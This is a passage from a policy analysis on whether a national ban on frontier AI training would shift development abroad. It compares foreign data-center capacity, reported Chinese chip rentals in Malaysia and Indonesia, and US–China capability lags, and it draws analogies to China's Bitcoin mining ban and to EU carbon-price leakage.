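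An American developer is unlikely to move its training to China. According to Epoch, Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of about 100,000 H100-equivalents, only 7 percent of Colossus 2's. Even Chinese developers look for chips in other countries because they can't get enough at home.

The American cloud company CoreWeave has a site in Norway with about 51,000 H100-equivalents, according to a copy of Epoch's data published by Globaia (2026), which also lists a site of about 46,000 in Melbourne, Australia. Semafor's *OpenAI to expand data center project into Norway* (2025) reported that OpenAI planned a 290-megawatt installation in Norway. But in November 2026 the Norwegian grid operator Statnett temporarily stopped reserving new capacity for data centers, according to Baxtel, an industry database. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* modelled what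 makes a country attractive for data centers and found that energy costs and tax incentives matter less than how quickly it can supply power.

At the end of September 2025, about three quarters of the more than 23 gigawatts of data center capacity under construction worldwide was in the US, according to Arnold (2026) of BloombergNEF. That may be changing. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) reports that North America's share of the power in newly proposed data centers above 100 megawatts fell from 80 percent in 2025 to 64 percent in the first half of 2026, while the share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14 to 21 percent. Half a year of proposals is weak evidence, since many proposed data centers are never built.

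Any list of foreign sites is also incomplete. Epoch AI estimates in its *Methodology* that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent, and most of the sites in it are American. Smaller data centers are the most likely to be missing.

### How many chips a run needs

A company with 100,000 H100 chips would need about 145 days for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest known runs of 2025. This assumes that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 20 percent of the speed at which Epoch rates it. Chips run below their rated speed because they spend time waiting for data and for one another, and because part of the work needs slower, more precise arithmetic.

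A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, needs far less. With 1,000 chips it takes 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or 29 days. Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates that chips reach half their rated speed, which would shorten both runs by about 60 percent.

If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, the smaller run costs about $1.7 million, which a small startup could pay, and the larger one costs about $870 million, which a large company could pay.

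The table applies the 4 × 10¹⁴ assumption to four foreign sites. The third column assumes the run uses every chip at the site, and the last column shows how much of the site a month-long run of 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Days for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Share of site for 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor, Malaysia (estimate for October 2026) | 584,000 | 25 | 0.2% |
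| Abu Dhabi, first two buildings (expected December 2026) | 253,000 | 57 | 0.4% |
| CoreWeave, Norway | 51,000 | 285 | 2% |
| Melbourne, Australia | 46,000 | 311 | 2% |

Apart from the US and China, only Malaysia seems able today to finish the larger run at a single site in less than half a year. The UAE could too once the first buildings in Abu Dhabi open. Norway and Australia could do it in nine or ten months if a developer took over the whole site, but a delay that long would make the result less valuable. Even in Johor, the chips may not work as one machine, because Epoch counts buildings near each other as one data center whether or not a network links them. Apart from the first two, the Johor buildings average roughly 60,000 to 75,000 H100-equivalents each, so a run on 100,000 would need a fast connection between at least two of them.

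Nearly any country with a modern data center could host the smaller run. A thousand H100s cost about $30 million and need roughly 1 to 1.5 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial building can supply. Dozens of countries might therefore be able to host it, and no public database lists all clusters of that size. The smaller run could also be more useful than its size suggests. Scher and colleagues observe that many near-frontier models used only slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and they estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴. A thousand chips could do that much training in under four months.

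However, frontier developers need chips for experiments and for serving customers as well as for large training runs, which is part of the reason OpenAI uses 1.7 million H100-equivalents and not 100,000. A company could move its final training run to Johor, but even the entire site would be too small for everything OpenAI does. The company could stop serving customers, since the ban might prevent it from selling new models at home anyway, but it could hardly do without experiments.

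A long interim period would also give a host country time to build data centers. The first buildings in Johor were running about 18 months after work on the land began, and Epoch AI expects about the same in Abu Dhabi. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to its *AI data centers*. If the treaty came within a year of the ban, developers could rent only what already existed or was almost complete. If it took three years, a foreign company could build a data center for them, provided it could buy the chips.

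### Chinese companies already rent chips abroad

The best current evidence for this route comes from China. According to Epoch AI's April 2026 report on smuggling, US export controls limit which AI chips companies may ship to China, but they generally allow Chinese customers to use the same chips through cloud services outside China, subject to restrictions on certain uses and checks against sanctions lists. The report's smuggling estimate excludes these rentals, and no public total for them seems to exist. Most of what is known comes from news reports that rely on unnamed sources.

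In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal described four Chinese engineers who had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with hard drives full of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center, and the engineers planned to take the finished model home. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips. If the chips were as fast as H100s, they could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days and one of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the House bill, in four months.

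In November 2025 the same newspaper reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Jakarta. An Indonesian telecommunications company had bought them for about $100 million. The chips amount to nearly 6,000 H100-equivalents and could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about seven weeks.

Large companies also train models abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers that non-Chinese companies own and run. According to its sources, training abroad had increased steadily since April 2025, when the US restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. DeepSeek still trained in China because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips. This timing is the closest thing to a measurement of leakage, as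 it suggests that the restriction moved some training abroad. But demand for computing power was rising everywhere in 2025, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway.

In March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. These chips are equivalent to about 90,000 H100s, enough for the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over five months. If the plan went ahead, a single customer would have nearly as much computing power as in the worked example. The Journal had earlier reported that ByteDance and Microsoft were spending billions of dollars on facilities in Johor, according to *Malaysia's Data Center Boom*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

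These cases show that a developer can train large models on rented chips in another country, and that foreign companies will sell the service. They are weaker evidence of how developers would respond to a ban, because the Chinese companies are getting around a foreign government's rule and their own government does not object to the training. If a ban covered work done remotely, American engineers who ran a prohibited training job in Malaysia from an office in San Francisco would be breaking the law of the country they live in, and American prosecutors could obtain their emails, contracts and payment records. If the ban covered only training on American soil, they could train abroad almost as easily as the Chinese companies do.

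### Several sites, ships and satellites

A developer that can't find 100,000 chips in one place could try to combine smaller sites. This already works over fast private links. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, in several data centers, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. Sites on different continents are harder to combine, because the chips normally exchange results at every training step. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, reduces this traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before the sites average their changes. In small tests, it needed up to 500 times less communication.

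The American startup Prime Intellect used a version of the method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. The company reported that the chips were busy 83 percent of the time. Training INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, so the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run is about 8,000 times larger.

If the method worked at that scale, the Norwegian and Australian sites could together complete the larger run in about 150 days, or 180 if they lost as much efficiency as INTELLECT-1 did. Either site alone would need at least nine months. Splitting a run would therefore increase the number of possible host countries. It would give the developer no legal advantage under limits that count a model's total training FLOP, and the developer would need the consent of several site owners instead of one. But nobody is known to have split a run of this size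 over such distances, and the loss of efficiency might be much greater with thousands of chips at each site.

Floating data centers exist mainly as prototypes and plans. Semafor published a photograph of a small one with solar panels in France. In July 2025, the Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and Kinetics, which is linked to the Turkish power-ship operator Karpowership, announced a plan to convert a ship into a data center of 20 to 73 megawatts by 2027. At the Norwegian site's power consumption, 73 megawatts would supply up to 88,000 H100-equivalents, so one large ship could in principle complete the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in about five and a half months.

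Putting a data center on a ship would save only a modest amount. Epoch estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt, with $26 billion going to servers and networks and $12 billion to buildings, land and utilities. A ship can reduce only the $12 billion. Its main advantage is that it can bring its own power supply to a port where a data center on land would wait years for a grid connection. It still needs thousands of scarce chips, and in port it is under the authority of the port's country.

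Data centers in orbit are a more distant possibility. The American startup Starcloud launched a satellite with one H100 in November 2025 and trained a very small language model on it. A single H100 would need about 79 years to do a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Finishing it in a month would take about 1,000 chips, which would need around ten times the power that the International Space Station's solar panels supply. Google estimated in 2025 that orbital data centers could roughly match the energy costs of those on the ground if launch prices fell from well over $1,000 a kilogram to below $200, which it thought possible by the mid-2030s. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centers. An American ban could presumably prevent those satellites from launching, since they would need an American launch licence.

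## Would foreign companies and government projects take over the work?

After a national ban, developers in other countries would continue their own projects. The ban could also make them work faster or slower than they had planned, and only that change counts as leakage.

### How far behind is the next developer?

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They expected the next closest developer to catch up in "a couple of years" if the US and China stopped together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere.

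Analysts usually measure such a lag by checking when an American model first reached the score of a rival's model. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. On this index, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. The first American model to score higher, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, had come out in November 2025, so the lag was five months.

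The measurements published in 2026 do not all compare the same things. Epoch AI compared Chinese and American models up to December 2025. Its figure for 2026 compares open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, so this is a rough proxy for comparing Chinese and American models.

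*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also compared open-weight and closed models, but only on cyberattacks, using 70 short tasks and several simulated networks to break into. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), calculated the lag of Kimi K3, a very large model that Moonshot AI of Beijing announced in July, on two indices. The newest figure is Epoch's estimate for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* in late 2026.

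| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability, 2023–2025 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general ability, since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cyberattacks | 4 to 7 (6 to 10 for most of 2025) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models, five fields | about 8 |
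| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models, Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Tom's Hardware, citing Epoch | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 |

The 2025 estimate of six months falls in the middle of these figures, and the choice of test explains much of the spread. Kimi K3 is about five months behind on Epoch's index but only a month and a half behind on the one from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the second index. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model "all but erased" the American lead, and pointed to its success in tests of front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models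 by a wide margin* reported that AISI and CAISI jointly tested the model's ability to attack software and found it far behind the leading American models. CAISI cautions that its estimate of this ability has a wide margin of error because it comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap in scores between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). Converting that gap into a lead in months requires knowing how fast the scores were rising.

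Release dates can also be misleading. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview, one of the strongest American models, at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. A ban would stop development at the companies' best internal models, which may be months ahead of anything on sale. But AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open-weight models, because its staff did not try to get the best performance out of them.

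The "couple of years" estimate for the next country is harder to check. Medium 3, which the French company Mistral released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index. That is about the same as an Anthropic model from October 2024, which suggests a lag of seven months. But Epoch's margin of error runs from 125 to 136, and the low end is roughly the score of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, more than two years before Medium 3. One model with such a wide margin isn't enough to tell whether the next country is half a year or two years behind.

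The next country also wouldn't need to start from its own models, because it could download Kimi K3 and continue training it. Halting Chinese companies would not prevent this, since a developer cannot take back published weights. A country with enough chips could therefore close the gap sooner than its own companies' record suggests.

### Catching up with a frozen frontier

The lags in the table measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. After a ban, the relevant measure is how long Chinese developers would need to reach the point where the Americans stopped, which scaling01 calls the forward-looking gap.

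Mythos Preview would score 161 on Epoch's index by scaling01's estimate, compared with about 155.5 for Kimi K3. At its recent pace, Moonshot would reach 161 around December 23, 2026, or 8.6 months after Mythos Preview came out, with a range of 7 to 10.6 months. This lag is well above the five months of the backward-looking measure because Anthropic had recently been gaining about 25 points a year and Moonshot about 14. The forecast assumes that Moonshot's progress stays linear, which the sudden jumps of recent years make doubtful.

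A rival that matched the frozen frontier would have a model about as good as one that already exists, not ASI. The ban is meant to stop the models that come after. Scher and colleagues say they don't know how much longer ASI would take. If it took another ten years, a rival that caught up after eight months would still have most of the way to go. How long a ban would delay ASI also depends on how fast the rival moves once it is in front.

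### What could speed rivals up

Chips would probably help Chinese developers more than anything else a ban could free up, because those developers are short of chips. After the US Commerce Department tightened its rules for Asian data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies, Z.ai reportedly postponed releases because it had fewer chips, while data centers in the region had spare capacity, according to Reuters and Bloomberg reports cited by Tom's Hardware. So the rentals in Malaysia and Indonesia that newspapers described in 2025 have become harder to arrange.

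An American ban could have the opposite effect if it left chips without buyers at home. According to estimates by Epoch AI and You, about 14 million H100-equivalents are in the US and 2 million are in China. If Chinese developers gained access to a tenth of the American chips, their computing power would rise by about 70 percent. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, since American companies would still use many of their chips to serve existing models, and export controls would determine who could buy or rent the rest.

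Investors would also look for somewhere else to put their money. Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 with a market value of $7 billion, which had grown to $65 billion by mid-July, according to CAISI. That was more than 600 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million. This happened without any ban, and shows that a Chinese developer can already raise a lot of money. Since January 2025, US rules have prohibited Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Investors from other countries face no such rule, and Americans could still put money into a French or Emirati developer.

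More money would have only a limited effect while chips are scarce. Private AI investment in the US was $285.9 billion, according to the AI Index figure cited by Caixin Global. A tenth of that would buy almost a million H100s at $30,000 each, but only if their sale were allowed.

Customers would probably switch to foreign models gradually, because the House bill would let American companies keep selling the models they had already released. A year after a ban, the newest models would come from abroad, and some foreign models are already cheap. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated a cost of $15.17 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, at the developers' advertised prices. MIRI's team expects foreign companies with lower safety costs to undercut companies in countries that joined the halt, and those companies to lobby their governments against it. Researchers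 who lost their projects could also help foreign developers, but mainly if they joined one that already had chips.

### What could slow them down

Chinese developers have learned a lot from American models, partly through distillation. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the American lead is about 6.5 months and would be about 13 without distillation. The article is a second-hand account on a market news site, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Tom's Hardware reports that better defences against distillation could widen the gap to nine months. It also reports that several leading Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress.

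There is some indirect evidence that Chinese developers use distillation, meaning that they train their models on the answers of American ones. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones since the second half of 2025, despite having fewer chips. scaling01 lists distillation as one possible reason, along with luck and training for well-known tests. The Decoder offers distillation as an explanation for Kimi K3's weakness at attacking software. American models refuse many such requests, so a model trained on their answers would presumably have had few examples to learn from.

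Models that American companies released before a ban would remain available. Foreign rivals could keep distilling them until they matched the best one, and after that they would have no better model to learn from. The US government could end the distillation sooner by restricting foreign access to the models, but that would also push foreign customers toward the rivals.

Rivals also learn from the leader which ideas work. OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024 and kept most of the method secret. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later and published how it had trained it. Knowing that such a model was possible probably saved DeepSeek some failed experiments. A leading developer has to run those experiments itself, so a Chinese company that overtook American companies under a freeze might well slow down.

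The effect of fear is the hardest to judge. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a US halt to its own development would be a sacrifice that signals it takes the danger seriously, and could make an international agreement more likely. They also say a domestic halt is unlikely to be stable for long, because other countries would eventually advance. Chinese officials who had been pushing their companies to keep up with the US might ease that pressure, or might see a chance to take the lead.

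American officials seem to pay only limited attention to the measured gap with China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the US would have to be to slow down comfortably, and none had a clear answer. Qian thinks the reason is mostly psychological, because perceived threats count for more than benchmarks. If officials in Beijing think the same way, a halt by American companies might not reassure them, particularly if they suspected the American government was continuing in secret.

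A ban would probably speed up rivals more before they caught up with the best existing American models than after. Until then, they could train their own models on the outputs of American ones and might gain extra chips, money and staff. Afterwards, they would keep any extra resources but would have to make further advances without American models to learn from. This judgement rests on scattered evidence, because no country has ever stopped its leading AI companies.

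### Bans that leave the government out

A ban on companies might leave the government free to do the same work. AI laws often make this exception explicitly. The EU's AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

A ban could also leave the government out by accident. American courts presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the government, so a law under which "no person" may train a model above a certain size might not cover federal agencies. In Britain, an Act of Parliament does not bind the Crown, meaning the state, unless the Act says so or clearly implies it, so the UK Supreme Court decided in 2017 that England's smoking ban did not apply in state prisons. Lawmakers who want a ban on frontier development to cover the army and the intelligence services should say so in the text.

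Work that a government continues at home under an exemption is not leakage, because the ban never stopped it. If a government took over three of the ten large training runs in the earlier example, the ban would stop only seven. But such work could cause leakage abroad, because a foreign government that saw American companies stop while the Pentagon hired their engineers would have good reason to start its own project.

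Barnett and Scher describe a scenario they call the US National Project, in which the American government races to develop advanced AI and control AI development worldwide. They rate the risk of misuse by terrorists as low in this scenario, since the government would keep the technology to itself, but rate the risks of losing control of the AI and of war between great powers as high. A national ban that exempted government work would stop private companies but still leave the country in this scenario.

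Building such a project securely would take time. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a government effort would need, calls for new data centers with security built in from the start, and for counterintelligence operations to disrupt similar projects in rival countries. It warns that "lead times for essential infrastructure are measured in years". A government in a hurry could instead take over companies' existing data centers and accept the risk that foreign spies already had access to them.

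### What governments are known to be doing

In 2025 and 2026, governments openly funded AI, bought it and provided computers for it, but companies trained the leading models. Nearly all the developers in Epoch AI's data are companies. A partial exception is Tsinghua University in Beijing, which Epoch AI lists as a co-developer of Z.ai's GLM-4.6.

The American government is mostly a customer of AI companies. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to adapt their models for national security. The largest public program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. Under it, the Energy Department is to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers and data in one platform and train AI models for science on it. One planned machine, Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory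 near Chicago, is to have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. At the speed assumed for the foreign data centers, it could complete a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 58 days. The program's stated goals do not include ASI, but a government that wanted to start its own frontier project could begin with such a machine.

China's government also relies on companies. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory released Intern-S1, a large model for scientific work built on a model from Alibaba. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the Chinese military had asked for DeepSeek's models in several tenders. Companies and state projects are less clearly separated in China than in the US, since Chinese officials already decide whether leading researchers may travel.

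Other governments have gone further in training their own models, though on a smaller scale. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus in September 2025. They trained its larger version, which has 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so this run took about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This openly documented public project used about six times the limit in the MIRI draft but stayed below the threshold in the House bill. Apertus performs far below frontier models.

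In August 2025, South Korea chose five teams of companies to develop national models with government support, aiming for at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. Gulf states invest in AI companies directly. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns the AI company Humain, and in November 2025 the US allowed Humain and the Emirati company G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips each. With its full allotment, either company could complete the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in about five and a half months. Neither has trained a frontier model, but one of them could try with government funding and engineers who have left American companies.

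### Secret projects

A government that had publicly agreed to stop could continue in secret. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons program, which Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged only in 1992. During the interim period, there would be no inspectors to detect such work.

A state could hide a small training run more easily than a large one. A military base could supply the 1.5 megawatts for a month-long run of 10²⁴ FLOP without attracting attention. The 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run would need up to 150 megawatts. Foreign satellites would probably detect the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but could not show what the chips were computing. Barnett and Scher point out that governments may keep AI chips in sensitive military facilities, where they would be reluctant to admit foreign inspectors.

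The AI Futures Project, a non-profit group, is less worried. Its plan *AI 2040* proposes that the US and China slow down together and check on each other, according to Axios' *First look*. In their summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox write that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that governments could declare, and that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects. The remaining 1 percent would still be about 200,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. A single government with all of them in one place could finish the larger run in about 72 days, but they would be scattered among many owners.

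Their argument also depends on open projects continuing to advance. Under a ban there would be none, so a covert project could spend three years on a training run that an American company would have finished in three months, and still end up ahead. A covert project is therefore more dangerous under a complete halt than under a joint slowdown, unless other governments find it in time.

A government outside any agreement could work openly and would have less reason to be patient. MIRI's team expects that a state might rush to build ASI if it believed it could succeed before others could stop it. Other countries would probably try to sabotage the project. If they had chips and doubted that sabotage would work, they might abandon their own restrictions and join the race.

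## What happened when other activities were banned in one country only?

Nobody has been able to measure how much frontier AI development a national ban would push abroad, but researchers have measured how much other activities relocated when a single country or bloc restricted them. China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining comes closest to an AI ban, because mining runs on specialised chips that the miners could ship elsewhere. Economists have studied Europe's carbon price for longer and in more detail. The 2001 US limit on federal money for embryonic stem-cell research is a useful comparison because the work depended on a small number of experts.

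### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency that runs without a central bank. Computers around the world compete to add the next batch of transactions to its public ledger by making enormous numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and the winner receives new bitcoins. The people who run these computers, called miners, use machines that can do nothing else. The network's hash rate is the number of guesses all the machines make per second. One exahash per second (EH/s) is 10¹⁸ guesses per second.

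In 2021 the Bitcoin network issued about 900 new bitcoins a day however many machines took part, and it made mining easier when miners dropped out. Anyone who kept mining after others stopped therefore earned more with the same machines.

China had 75 percent of the world's Bitcoin hash rate in September 2019, according to TechSpot's *Bitcoin mining bounces back in China*. Its share had fallen to about half just before the government outlawed mining in June 2021, according to The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*. The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* reported a steady decline between April 2020 and April 2021, while institutional investors in North America were becoming more prominent.

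Anyone can estimate the total hash rate from the public ledger, but the ledger doesn't show where the machines are. The main source on location is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), which uses data from mining pools, companies through which miners combine their machines and share the rewards. The total hash rate fell to a low of 57.47 EH/s on June 27, 2021. Less than six months later, on December 21, it had recovered to 193.64 EH/s, almost the level before China's ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248.11 EH/s.

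The table shows each country's hash rate in EH/s, according to the pools' data, with its share of the world total in brackets. The Kazakh figure for August and the Chinese figure for January are calculated from the published shares.

| Country | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 42.7 (35.4%) | 71.0 (37.8%) |
| China | 0 | 39.6 (21.1%) |
| Kazakhstan | 21.9 (18.1%) | 24.8 (13.2%) |
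| Canada | 11.5 (9.6%) | 12.2 (6.5%) |
| Russia | 13.6 (11.2%) | 8.7 (4.7%) |
| Iran | 3.8 (3.1%) | 0.2 (0.1%) |

The US gained the most bitcoin mining after China's 2021 ban, especially in Georgia, Texas and Kentucky, where miners found cheap electricity, space in existing facilities and favorable laws. But American mining had already grown from 15.7 to 26.2 EH/s between January and June 2021, faster than the network as a whole. Kazakhstan became the second-largest host within weeks and then ran short of power. After outages in late 2021 and a week-long internet shutdown in January 2022, its government raised taxes on miners and began to pursue unregistered ones.

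China's reported hash rate was zero in July and August and 30.47 EH/s in September. The Cambridge Centre doubts that anyone could have built hidden sites on that scale in a month. It thinks many miners never stopped, and at first used foreign proxy servers to disguise their location. The Centre's figures support this. The world total rose by only about 16 EH/s from August to September while China's rose by about 30 EH/s, so the hash rate reported elsewhere must have fallen by about 14 EH/s. Some of the mining that seemed to have moved abroad in the summer had probably stayed in China, in small, scattered sites that often used off-grid electricity.

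The leakage rate for this ban is hard to calculate. If China had half of the network in January 2021, its hash rate fell from roughly 75 to 40 EH/s over the following year, while the rest of the world's rose from 75 to 148, about twice as much as China's fell. Leakage can't explain all of this increase, because the price of Bitcoin reached a record in November 2021 and would have attracted new miners anyway. The ban kept world mining below its earlier level for about six months, and nobody knows how much higher the total would have been without it. It may not have helped the environment, since the Centre cites research suggesting that the move made Bitcoin's environmental footprint worse.

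Like mining machines, AI chips are valuable for their weight and work wherever there is enough power, and several countries want to host them. A ban could also make continuing more attractive to developers who believe that whoever builds ASI first will gain the most from it.

However, each mining machine runs independently over an ordinary internet connection, so a miner can split a business among a dozen sheds, which is much harder to do with a large training run. Mining also needs no rare skills. China banned mining but did not stop the machines from leaving. Two Chinese companies, Bitmain and MicroBT, made most of them and kept selling to customers abroad, whereas the US already controls exports of AI chips.

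The hidden mining inside China is more worrying for a ban with a low compute limit. China could not find all its miners, so another government might well miss the thousand or so chips that can complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month.

### Carbon prices in Europe

The leakage rate, a measure from climate economics, is the increase in emissions that a climate policy causes outside the countries that adopt it, divided by the reduction inside them. If the rate is above 100 percent, the policy increases world emissions.

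A carbon price can move emissions abroad in several ways. Factories that pay it may lose customers to foreign rivals, or their owners may build the next plant elsewhere. When the regulated countries burn less coal and oil, world fuel prices also fall, and other countries burn more. But a carbon price can also reduce emissions abroad, because companies that face it develop cleaner technology that then spreads to other countries. If that effect is strong enough, emissions abroad fall overall, which is called negative leakage.

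Most estimates of carbon leakage come from computer models of world trade, run before a policy takes effect. Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, collected 310 estimates from 25 studies. Without any measure against leakage, the estimates typically ranged from 5 to 25 percent, with a mean of 14. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, found a much wider range in a newer set of 25 modelling studies, from −8.25 to 90 percent, with a mean of about 27. Such a wide range reflects the models' assumptions as much as the policies. One important assumption is how readily customers replace domestic goods with foreign ones. Branger and Quirion found that assuming high rather than low substitution raised the estimated leakage rate by about 3.4 percentage points.

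Both reviews found that leakage falls as more countries join, but disagree about how much. In Chen and colleagues' statistical analysis, each additional 10 percentage points of world emissions under the policy lowered the leakage rate by about 4.7 points. Branger and Quirion found that expanding the policy from Europe alone, with 15 percent of world emissions, to a coalition with 71 percent lowered the rate by only about 7 points. Which countries join may matter more than how many. In one model that Chen and colleagues cite, leakage through competition from foreign producers dropped from 28 to 3 percent when China joined the EU in adopting the policy.

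Studies of what actually happened have mostly found less leakage than the models predicted. The EU Emissions Trading System, which started in 2005, requires power stations and large factories to hold a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and companies can buy and sell the permits. Smaller plants are exempt, so some multinational companies in Europe own regulated plants and others don't. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) compared 261 companies that owned regulated plants with 861 that didn't, using the emissions by region that they had reported to a non-profit organisation for 2007 to 2014. If the regulated companies had been moving emissions abroad, Europe's share of their total should have fallen relative to the others'. It did not, and the results ruled out a leakage rate above 14 percent. The regulated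 companies also cut emissions outside Europe.

That upper limit equals Branger and Quirion's mean, so the result contradicts the high forecasts but not a typical one. The result also covers only shifts within companies, so it would miss a European steelmaker that lost customers to an unrelated foreign one. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, looked for that kind of leakage in trade flows and found no evidence of it either.

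Chen and colleagues pooled after-the-fact studies from several countries and found no significant effect on trade in goods or on shifts within companies, but a clear effect on where companies invested. Studies of German and Italian companies, summarised by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, fit this pattern. In Germany, the few companies that invested more abroad had less capital tied up in plants, so they could presumably move more easily. In Italy, the carbon price had only a small effect on the number of new foreign subsidiaries but a larger one on production in existing ones.

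The most direct evidence against the reassuring studies comes from Africa. *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries* (Känzig, Marenz and Olbert, 2024) mapped almost 16,000 African subsidiaries of more than 1,500 multinationals and estimated emissions around each site from 2010 to 2019. When a company's exposure to European carbon prices rose by one standard deviation, emissions at its African sites rose by more than 2 percent, with stronger effects in countries with lax environmental rules. The companies also reduced investment in Europe while their worldwide investment stayed about the same. The 2 percent rise is not a leakage rate, though. If the African sites emit much less than the European ones, the extra tonnes could be a tiny fraction of the European reduction.

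The early permit system was also mild. Governments gave vulnerable industries many free permits, so moving a factory would rarely have been worth the cost. World Commerce Review's *The EU must stop carbon leakage at the border* argues that the price of permits has since risen and that the old findings may no longer hold. But leakage can occur even when permits are cheap. Chen and colleagues report that companies shifted investment and emissions away from China's regional pilot systems, where a permit cost about $5 a tonne on average. Those companies could move work to another province, which is easier than moving it to another continent.

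### What border adjustments change

A border carbon adjustment is a charge on imports based on the emissions from making them. It removes foreign producers' cost advantage in the regulated market, and some versions also refund the carbon price to exporters so they can compete abroad. In the studies that Branger and Quirion collected, the mean leakage rate was 6 percent with an adjustment, and their statistical analysis estimated that an adjustment lowered the rate by about 6 percentage points, other things being equal. Coverage made the most difference, as applying the charge to all sectors rather than only energy-intensive ones cut the rate by almost 11 more points.

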